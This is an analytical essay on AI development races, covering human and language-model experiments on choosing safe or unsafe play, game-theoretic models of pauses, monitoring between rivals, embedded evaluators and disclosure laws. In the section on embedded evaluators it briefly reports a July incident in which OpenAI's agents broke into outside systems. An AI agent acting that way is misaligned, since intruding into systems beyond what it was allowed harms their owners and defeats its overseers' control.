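None of these experiments mentioned AI. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han asked people to act as companies in a technological race. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 completed the experiment.

The participants played in pairs. In each round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The round also paid a small number of points, with the other player's choice in the columns:

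| Own choice | Other chooses Safe | Other chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of this was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, someone who chose Unsafe half the time and won had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Players who finished behind kept their small round payments and faced no setback.

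Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected participants to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found practically no difference. They also expected participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, to predict their behavior in the race, but found that these attitudes did not.

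From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time at each of the two higher levels. Even this gap is uncertain, because the researchers added the 10 percent condition after seeing the first results, and about 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent condition. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the gap is not statistically significant.

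The clearest pattern was that participants imitated the other player. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the other player had just chosen it. One would expect this from players who think restraint is worthwhile only when it is mutual.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, fear of falling behind, is weaker than the evidence for imitation. In the most detailed regression, when both players chose Safe in the previous round, each additional step of lead reduces the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who fall behind take more risks. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant without a control for the player's first choice (p = 0.113). For players who have just chosen Unsafe, the estimate has the opposite sign, so a larger lead goes with more risk. All these patterns came from exploratory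 analyses, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn that they may not be causal.

### Which equilibrium should players have reached?

The payoffs make it possible to compare these choices with risk dominance. Suppose players can only be always safe or always unsafe, and let r be the maximum risk. Over an average race of nine rounds, the expected payoffs are:

| Own strategy | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
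|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | (1 − r)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = (1 − r) × 121.6 | (1 − r)(50 + 9 × 2) = (1 − r) × 68 |

Safety is the best response to a safe rival when r is at least 0.515, because its payoff of 59 is then at least racing's payoff of (1 − r) × 121.6. Racing is the best response to an unsafe rival when r is at most 0.921, because its payoff of (1 − r) × 68 is then at least safety's payoff of 5.4. Fernández Domingos and Han show that mutual safety and mutual racing are both equilibria between these two values of r.

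They do not work out which of the two is risk-dominant, so the calculation is added here. Against a rival thought equally likely to use either strategy, safety and racing are equally good when

59 + 5.4 = (1 − r)(121.6 + 68).

This gives an r of about 0.66. Always unsafe is risk-dominant below that level and always safe above it. The next table also shows how likely a rival must be to play safe before a player should prefer safety.

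| Maximum risk | Equilibria | Risk-dominant strategy | Confidence needed | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Racing | Always unsafe | No level is enough | 64% |
| 60% | Both | Always unsafe | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | Both | Always safe | 3% | 56% |

Participants chose Unsafe as often at 90 percent as at 60 percent, whereas risk dominance predicts a sharp drop. At 90 percent, they chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though a player who saw just a 3 percent chance of a safe rival should have preferred always safe to always unsafe.

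This is not a fair test of the global game. Both players knew the risk exactly, so there were no private signals to select an equilibrium. The game was also repeated, so a player could begin cautiously and respond to what the other did. Most importantly, the calculation leaves out strategies that depend on the rival's behavior. One such strategy is to choose Unsafe once and then copy the rival's last choice. Against a rival who is always safe, a player using it finishes half a step ahead and wins the prize after a single Unsafe choice. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, this player has a 10 percent chance of a setback and an expected payoff of about 99, compared with 59 for always staying safe. Always safe is therefore not an equilibrium when such strategies are available.

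Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model that includes two copying strategies, one that starts Safe and one that starts Unsafe. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start Safe and then copy. At 60 percent, every equilibrium involves racing. They then simulated a population in which successful strategies spread by imitation. With the main settings, 99 percent of choices were Unsafe at the lowest risk, 98 percent at 60 percent risk and 2 percent at 90 percent risk.

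The richer model also predicts a large switch between the two higher levels of risk, but people did not make that switch. The simulation comes closer to their average behavior when Fernández Domingos and Han add so much noise that payoffs have very little influence on which strategies spread, although the incentives then explain little of that behavior.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play this race in August 2026. They compared seven models with the human participants over the first five rounds. The human participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5.4-nano was close to that at 54 percent. GPT-5-nano (17 percent), Claude Sonnet 5 (22 percent) and Claude Opus 5 (33 percent) chose it less often, while the three Gemini models chose it more often, from 73 to 83 percent of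 the time.

The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices for five of them, based on ten races at each risk level, alongside the human figures from the second round on.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
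| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

None of the five models switches at a risk of 0.66. The Gemini models become gradually more careful as the risk rises, while GPT-5-nano is careful at every level. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, behaved like a player with a cutoff. It chose Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. It chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time on average, which suggests that it also chose Safe at a risk of 60 percent, where racing is risk-dominant. If so, it switched at a lower risk than the calculation predicts, closer to the point where mutual safety first becomes an equilibrium.

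GPT-5.4-nano differs greatly from people in ways that its average does not show. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns. The human participants showed all eleven, while most models showed only a few. The other player's last choice best predicted a person's next one. The best predictor for GPT-5-nano was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk.

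It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the race, because Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in an eighth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and got expected payoffs right only 17 percent of the time. It is a small model, so the other seven may have understood the race much better, but its results show that a model can make plausible moves without being able to follow the game.

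Instructions also had a large effect. Pham and colleagues varied how they described the executive a model was playing, using six descriptions that ranged from very cautious to very willing to take risks. In every model tested this way, the share of Unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the most risk-taking description than with the most cautious one. By contrast, people's own attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. A model's choices in this game may therefore reflect the role it was given more than any judgment about its rival.

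### Language models in stag hunts

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on stories about AI risks instead of points and steps. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to turn entries in a database of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, each with the structure of a simple two-player game, including 317 stag hunts. A model read each story from both players' sides and chose an action for each player.

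In the stag hunts, 15 models chose what was best for both players 57 percent of the time on average, ranging from 20 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 85 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B. Capability did not explain the differences, since GPT-5.2 scored 31 percent and the older GPT-5.1 scored 55 percent. The average combines stag hunts with different payoffs, so it does not show whether the models followed risk dominance.

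A self-interested player would cooperate more in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. In the benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash did so, cooperating 85 percent of the time in the stag hunt and 18 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated less in the stag hunt (70 percent) than in the prisoner's dilemma (98 percent), as did four other models. These five models may have been willing to give something up for the common good but reluctant to rely on the other player.

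Cobben and colleagues also added descriptions of institutions to the stories for six of the models. Across all types of game, a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each player raised the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In games of chicken, models told that the other side would back down often pressed ahead, and mutual disasters rose from 6 percent of cases to 38 percent with contracts and 26 percent with messages. This fits the theory, because reassurance encourages restraint only where restraint is the best response to restraint. But the models only read about these institutions, so the results don't show that a real mediator would have the same effect.

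The wording of a scenario also affects what models choose. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken stories, most models chose the selfish action more often. When they removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemma and left only the numbers, the models chose the selfish action about 91 percent of the time.

### From subjects to companies

A student in an experiment chooses between A and B alone, for a few euros, and gets to try again many times. A company's decision to pause involves executives, investors and employees, and the company may have only one chance to make it. The company can also spend months studying its rivals, which might bring its behavior closer to the theory's predictions or just make it more confident in its own estimates.

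The student experiments are most useful as a test of how people reason under favorable conditions. The students knew the rules exactly and had plenty of practice, but they didn't follow the predicted cutoffs precisely. We have even less reason to trust an exact cutoff for companies, whose values of θ and c nobody can measure. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over. Students took the cooperative risk more readily when the safe alternative paid less or when fewer others had to join, and similar changes in incentives could influence executives too.

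The AI-race experiment's story is closer to the real industry than its payoffs are, because a rival's setback could not hurt careful players. Participants could also see each other's choices and progress after every round, while real developers can hide much of their work. The tendency to copy a rival's last move therefore depends partly on information that companies may not have.

The results for language models are even harder to apply to companies. Pham and colleagues do not treat the models as substitutes for human participants, and the models' choices depend too strongly on their assigned roles to show what an executive would do. The results are more relevant to companies that ask such models for strategic advice, because the advice could change with the wording of the question.

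None of these experiments gave players private signals about a disaster that could harm them both, which is the situation in a global game between AI developers.

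## Does transparency make restraint more likely?

A developer can disclose how dangerous its models are, how capable they are, whether it has slowed down, or under what conditions it would slow down. Its rivals draw a different conclusion from each of these, and some of the conclusions favor racing. The effect also depends on who receives the information. If a developer tells only a regulator or an outside evaluator, its rivals learn nothing until the recipient publishes or acts on the information.

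### Evidence of danger

Suppose θ = 4 and c = 10, and two developers privately estimate θ at 3.4 and 4.7. Each sends its estimate to a regulator, which keeps both secret. Neither developer learns anything about the danger or its rival, so both still race. If the regulator instead publishes the average, 4.05, each developer can work out its rival's estimate. Both then have the same information and know it, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium again. But if the average were 6, publishing it would make mutual racing possible where private uncertainty had ruled it out. Publishing the pooled evidence is therefore most useful when the danger is real but too small for restraint to be risk-dominant.

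More evidence of danger can also prolong a race if the danger remains after everyone stops. In the main version of *Racing to Ruin*, the risk comes only from further development. Fudenberg and Koh also consider technology that, once built, carries a permanent risk of collapse. In that case, once its rival has stopped, a firm stops only if the proportional gain in profits from further progress is below λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the existing hazard, λ′ is how fast further progress raises it, and r is the rate at which the firm discounts future profits. Evidence that λ is higher, with λ′ unchanged, lowers this threshold and so makes the firm less likely to stop.

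Suppose r is 5 percent a year, and another year of progress would raise profits by 5 percent and the annual hazard by one percentage point. If the existing hazard is 5 percent, the ratio is 0.01/0.10, or 10 percent, which exceeds the profit gain, so the firm stops. If the existing hazard is 25 percent, the ratio is only 3.3 percent and the firm continues, because it has less expected future profit to lose. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. A report that current models are already dangerous could therefore encourage a firm to continue, while a report that the next generation will be much worse could encourage it to stop.

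Danger is also hard to document without revealing capability. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that sharing test results before a model's release could alert competitors to coming improvements and lead them to rush their own releases. One remedy it proposes is to report only whether a model has crossed a high threshold, which reveals less. The warning is an argument rather than a finding, but it describes the case in which a report raises both c and θ.

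### Capabilities

Learning a rival's capabilities can make a race less intense or more so, depending on how close the competitors are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that can improve their chance of being first by making a dangerous technology less safe. States compete less if they discover that they are far apart in capability, but have more reason to sacrifice safety if they discover that they are close.

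*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier version marked as a preliminary draft, illustrates this with a model of two competitors. Each has a capability that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to some upper limit, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A competitor's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e measures enmity.

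In the extreme case, the better performer always wins. If both developers know each other's capabilities and e = 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.9 can be perfectly safe and still win. A leader ahead by only 0.18 chooses a safety level of 0.2, so if it wins, the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

Emery and colleagues compare this public knowledge with private knowledge, where each competitor knows only its own capability, and with hidden capabilities, where neither knows even its own. Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the odds of winning. In a simulation with e = 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous only when decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning.

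In less decisive races, cutting corners improves a developer's odds of winning by less. Competitors that know they are far apart then quickly become safer, while those that know only their own capabilities never learn that one of them has little chance of winning. Races in which developers don't know even their own capabilities are never more dangerous than the other two kinds, but this has little practical use because a developer can hardly avoid learning what its own models can do.

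If a lead of a few months could decide the race between the top American developers, publishing precise measures of their internal progress might make them less careful. But each may be racing because it overestimates the others' secret progress, in which case disclosure would help. The model gives no way to tell which is more likely. It also leaves out pauses and uncertainty about the danger, so it describes how news about capabilities affects safety effort, not how developers choose between two stable outcomes.

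Telling only a government avoids giving rivals this news. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), based on role-playing exercises, suggests that mandatory transparency could play a critical role even if only officials received the information. Players in every game stole model weights or algorithmic secrets, and the victims often didn't notice until late. These are the organizers' impressions, not the results of a controlled experiment. Still, the thefts suggest that a developer may not control who learns about its capabilities.

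### Seeing a rival stop

*Racing to Ruin* gives the fullest analysis of transparency about conduct. In its model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops can never resume. A firm's profits grow at the rate α from its own progress and shrink at the rate β from its rival's. Until both firms have stopped, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at the rate λ.

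If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and it is common knowledge that both are rational, the race always ends. At some point the risk of going further outweighs the gain in profits, at least for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops at this point knows that its rival will notice and stop too, so neither goes beyond it. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can adjust their speeds, mutual racing remains an equilibrium no matter how quickly they see each other's progress. A slowdown is less reassuring to a rival than a permanent stop because a firm can reverse it.

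Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. The firm detects the stop at rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. When it does, it learns that the rival has stopped but not when. Until then, it can't tell whether the rival is still racing or has already stopped.

In their example, r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. If the unit of time is a year, a race carries a 63 percent chance of disaster within the first year. A firm's future profits, in multiples of its current annual profit, are then worth:

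- 10 if both firms stop now, which is 1/r;
- 1.18 if both race forever, which is 1/(r + λ − α + β);
- 0.74 if the firm stops and its rival never does, which is 1/(r + λ + β).

If the rival follows once it notices, stopping is worth between 0.74 and 10. Stopping is better than racing forever when the detection rate ω is above rα/(λ − α + β), which is 1/15 here. With slower detection, racing forever is self-enforcing, although there are also equilibria in which both firms stop.

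A rate of 1/15 means an average lag of 15 years, while the race would end in disaster after one year on average. News this slow is enough only because mutual stopping is worth more than eight times as much as mutual racing, so even a small chance that the rival will follow in time justifies the risk. Real developers may see a much smaller difference between the two outcomes. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the maximum lag falls from 15 years to 7.

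Faster detection guarantees that the race ends, but each firm would still rather stop second and keep a small permanent lead. With an average detection lag of one month, the payoff from stopping second is about 0.5 higher than from stopping first, but each month of joint racing lowers each firm's payoff by about 0.6, so neither can gain by holding out for long. In general, the expected delay is at most roughly proportional to the detection lag.

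### When a rival might never stop

These results assume that each firm is certain its rival would follow. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that either firm could be a type that never stops, whatever it learns. Trust is then the odds that the rival is rational. With odds of 0.09, or a probability of about 8 percent, a rational firm can consider four plans:

- Race forever.
- Stop first, and hope that the rival is rational and notices soon.
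- Stop at an agreed date, when a rational rival will stop too.
- Wait to verify, by racing past the agreed date and stopping only on news that the rival has stopped.

The next table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to their example, with ω rising from left to right.

| Plan | ω = 0.25 (4-year lag) | ω = 0.5 (2 years) | ω = 1 (1 year) | ω = 2 (6 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race forever against a rival that does the same | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
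| Stop first | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Stop together | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Wait to verify | 1.42 | 1.53 | 1.65 | 1.75 |

With a four-year lag, a firm that expects a rational rival to stop at the agreed date prefers to stop too, because waiting would expose it to years of needless risk before it learned that the rival had kept its word. With a two-year lag, waiting becomes the better plan. But if both firms wait for the other to stop, neither does, so simultaneous stopping is no longer an equilibrium once ω rises above about 0.43. Stopping first doesn't become worthwhile until ω reaches about 1.79, or a lag of just under seven months. Between these values, both firms race in every equilibrium, even if both are rational, so somewhat better monitoring can rule out restraint that was previously possible.

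The level of trust at which this happens depends on the speed of detection. For ω = 0.5, there are three zones:

- If a firm gives its rival less than about a 9 percent chance of being rational, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may both stop at once or both race forever. Simultaneous stopping works if each expects it, but neither will stop first.
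- Above 17 percent, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise race forever. The chance that two rational firms never stop is then at most the square of the ratio between the boundary odds and the actual odds. If a rival is as likely to be rational as not, this limit is about 4 percent.

Faster detection lowers the trust a firm needs to stop first, but never below about 5 percent in this example. It also raises the trust firms need to stop simultaneously, until the middle zone disappears when ω is about 0.91.

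Even when faster detection makes stopping first worthwhile, it does not guarantee restraint. At odds of 0.09 and ω = 2, the chance that two rational firms race forever could still be as high as about 90 percent. Immediate detection would lower that upper limit only to about 30 percent. The firms can do better if they agree on which of them will stop first, because that firm then has a reason to stop and the other has a reason to follow. Developers trying to arrange a pause may therefore need to agree on who stops first as well as on monitoring.

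The trust required looks low because the danger in this example is so high. With a hazard of 0.6 and ω = 0.5, a firm would need to be about 38 percent confident in its rival before restraint was possible. Nobody knows which detection speeds are harmful for real developers, or whether their current monitoring falls in that range. The mechanism is more credible than the numbers, since anyone who loses little by waiting for proof has less reason to move without it.

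### Conditional commitments

In this model, trust means a firm's confidence that its rival would stop once it knew the firm had stopped. A sincere conditional promise from the rival provides this information. In the example with a two-year lag, a promise that raised the firm's confidence from 8 to 20 percent would be enough to make stopping first better than racing forever. Faster detection would not have the same effect on a firm that thought its rival would see the stop and continue anyway.

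A conditional promise is hard to check because the condition may never arise. For example, Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' risk reduction depends on strong evidence about all of them. Rivals can't observe what Anthropic would do if that evidence existed, so they can only look for indirect evidence, such as whether the promise is specific enough that others would notice if the company broke it, or whether the company has made plans for a pause. An evaluator who can speak to staff could look into whether such plans exist, but the findings would affect rivals' trust only if the evaluator shared them.

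Because the condition depends on evidence about competitors, a developer that publishes good evidence of its own safety reassures its rivals and may also trigger their commitments.

### Checking a pause while computing power grows

Detecting a breach is useful only if the other side still has time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates this response time for a pause between two countries. One country leads by six months, and both freeze their capabilities but continue safety research. Their computing power still doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it waits two years, it needs only 5.7 months, because it can use much more computing power. The leader then has about half as long to respond, even though the capability gap has not changed.

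Without monitoring, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both advance. If one advances while its rival pauses, it gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. But if monitors discover the breach in time, the rival advances too and both get 1.

If q is the chance of timely discovery, a secret advance is worth 3.2 − 2.2q against a rival that pauses. This is no more than 2.5 when q is at least 32 percent. Monitoring is also expensive, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. The required intensity rises as the response time shrinks:

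| Month of the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Value of cooperation after monitoring costs | Can the pause continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No |

The two countries can sustain a pause only until month 18.9, when the cost of sufficient monitoring equals the whole gain from cooperation. Halving that cost extends the limit to month 31.8, while doubling it makes a pause unsustainable even at the start. A verified commitment by the follower to match the leader's safety research extends the limit to month 25.5, because it makes cooperation less risky and more valuable.

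Monitoring on this scale removes the temptation to cheat, but not the fear that a rival will. Gan points out that mutual racing is still an equilibrium, so monitoring has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If a breach by either country has the same chance q of timely discovery, a country loses 2.2q − 0.7 by leaving mutual restraint and 0.4(1 − q) by leaving mutual racing. Restraint is risk-dominant only when the first loss is larger, which requires q to be above 42 percent. An agreement that relies on the minimum of 32 percent could therefore fail because of slight doubts about the other side.

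The minimum monitoring needed to deter a breach also leaves a 68 percent chance that a breach would succeed if attempted. To reduce this to 10 percent at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend much more on monitoring, about 5.2, which is more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

More evenly matched rivals have even less time. In the main example, the follower relies mostly on ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these remain as the follower catches up. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader and relied on its own research would close the six-month gap in 4.4 months. No pause could then start at the baseline cost of monitoring, but one would be possible if that cost were halved. The leading American companies resemble this case more than the main example, although Gan's model is about governments and the companies' payoffs could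 be quite different.

Extreme danger also undermines the agreement, which depends on each country's willingness to restart if it catches the other cheating. Gan's main example assumes a milder risk than the technical scenario behind it, in which a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and monitoring cannot deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, the risk is low enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

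Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so none of these dates is a forecast. Still, growth in computing power is a reason to expect the same inspections to provide less protection late in a pause than at the beginning. The model also counts monitoring only as an expense, although Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to check compliance can itself threaten a country's security.

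### Embedded evaluators

One way to limit that threat is to let outsiders see sensitive information but publish only their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announces that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, are getting "employee-like access". METR will publish its findings about the risks. Anthropic says it cannot make everything public because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

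This arrangement separates evidence of danger from evidence of capability fairly well. Rivals can read METR's judgment of the risks without learning how Anthropic trained the model. They will still infer something about its capability, since a finding that a model could cause serious harm implies that it can do difficult things.

The timing of access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems. The problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses only internally. Apollo Research is preparing to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about timing follows from what happened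 in July.

For a pause, evaluators would have to report different information, such as whether a large training run had started or stopped, which rivals cannot see for months. If an evaluator published this every three months, a stop at a random time would become public after six weeks on average. A standing duty to announce any change could reduce the delay to days. METR's published risk assessments may not include this information, and the access Anthropic describes does not by itself create a duty to provide it.

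Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly whether they hold. Evaluators could check claims about conduct in the same way, such as "we have not trained a model above this size since November". A rival would find a yes or no from an independent evaluator easier to use than a long risk assessment, and the answer would reveal little else.

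Rivals also have to believe the evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI and Anthropic still have considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work directly. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic lists independence as a requirement for evaluators and is also working with SecureBio. Even without proof of bias, a rival has reason to discount a favorable report if it suspects that other readers will.

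OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors, who include METR and Apollo Research, but writes that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. He hopes this first phase will lead to fuller access. If he is right about the gap, Anthropic is currently easier to verify than OpenAI, so its rivals can be more confident of its restraint than it can be of theirs.

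METR now works with both companies, so its position is similar to that of the neutral mediator in the electronic mail game. If both companies agreed, METR could announce to them on the same day that both had met the conditions for a pause. Neither would have to stop first, and each would know that the other had received the same notice. But if confidentiality prevents METR from telling one company what it has learned at the other, it can't use that knowledge to coordinate them.

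### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pause after the July incident showed rivals how it had acted, but gave them little evidence of what OpenAI would do if they slowed down. A rival that saw the pause could reasonably have become more worried about the technology without becoming more confident in OpenAI's restraint.

When Anthropic announced that it had postponed its next training run until January, competitors could not verify this independently. A company that wanted to lull its rivals could have made the same statement. Embedded evaluators could make the next such announcement easier to believe.

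Both were also temporary, whereas stops in *Racing to Ruin* are permanent. In that model, a rival follows a stop because the firm that stopped can never pull ahead, but a rival that sees a temporary pause has to consider what happens afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh note that when stops are reversible, the threat to resume can sustain a race well past the point where it would otherwise have ended, but it can also enforce an earlier stop. Temporary pauses could therefore produce better or worse results than permanent ones, and detecting a restart becomes as important as detecting a stop.

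### What the law makes known

Disclosure laws for AI have mostly covered safety risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, release a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires incident reports to the state within 72 hours.

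The table compares these duties with the voluntary measures. It gives the main terms of the laws as adopted, which later amendments may change.

| Measure | What it reveals | Who learns it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's work at Anthropic | Danger | The public gets METR's conclusions; METR sees much more | When METR publishes |
| OpenAI's pause | Conduct | Everyone | After the pause had begun |
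| Anthropic's delay | Conduct | Everyone | Before the postponed run begins |
| California: frameworks and model reports | Danger and some planned conduct | Everyone | By the release of a new model |
| California: incident reports | Danger | The state | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| EU: incident reports | Danger | The AI Office | Without undue delay |
| EU: notice of very large models | Capability and some conduct | The European Commission, which keeps a public list | Within two weeks |
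| New York: incident reports | Danger | The state | Within 72 hours |

Even when a developer must report an incident to a regulator quickly, its rivals may not find out soon. California's law exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the state's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, must be anonymous and combine several incidents. A rival may learn that the industry had many incidents that year without learning which company was involved or whether its own systems have the same weakness. Confidentiality protects sensitive information and may encourage honest reporting, but it does little to create shared beliefs among developers.

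Confidential reports can still change the outcome if the regulator acts on them. It could warn every developer about a common weakness without naming the company that found it, or impose penalties that make racing less attractive. Developers could all see this action and would respond to it, even though the evidence behind it remained secret. If the regulator doesn't act, a confidential report doesn't change what each developer expects of its rivals.

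The European notice of very large models comes closest to monitoring conduct. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets a threshold for the computing power used in training, or after the developer knows that it will. The notice can therefore reveal a large training run before the model is released. But it was not designed to verify a pause, and rivals can't learn from it when a developer has stopped. None of the duties in the table requires a developer to announce that it has slowed down or started again.
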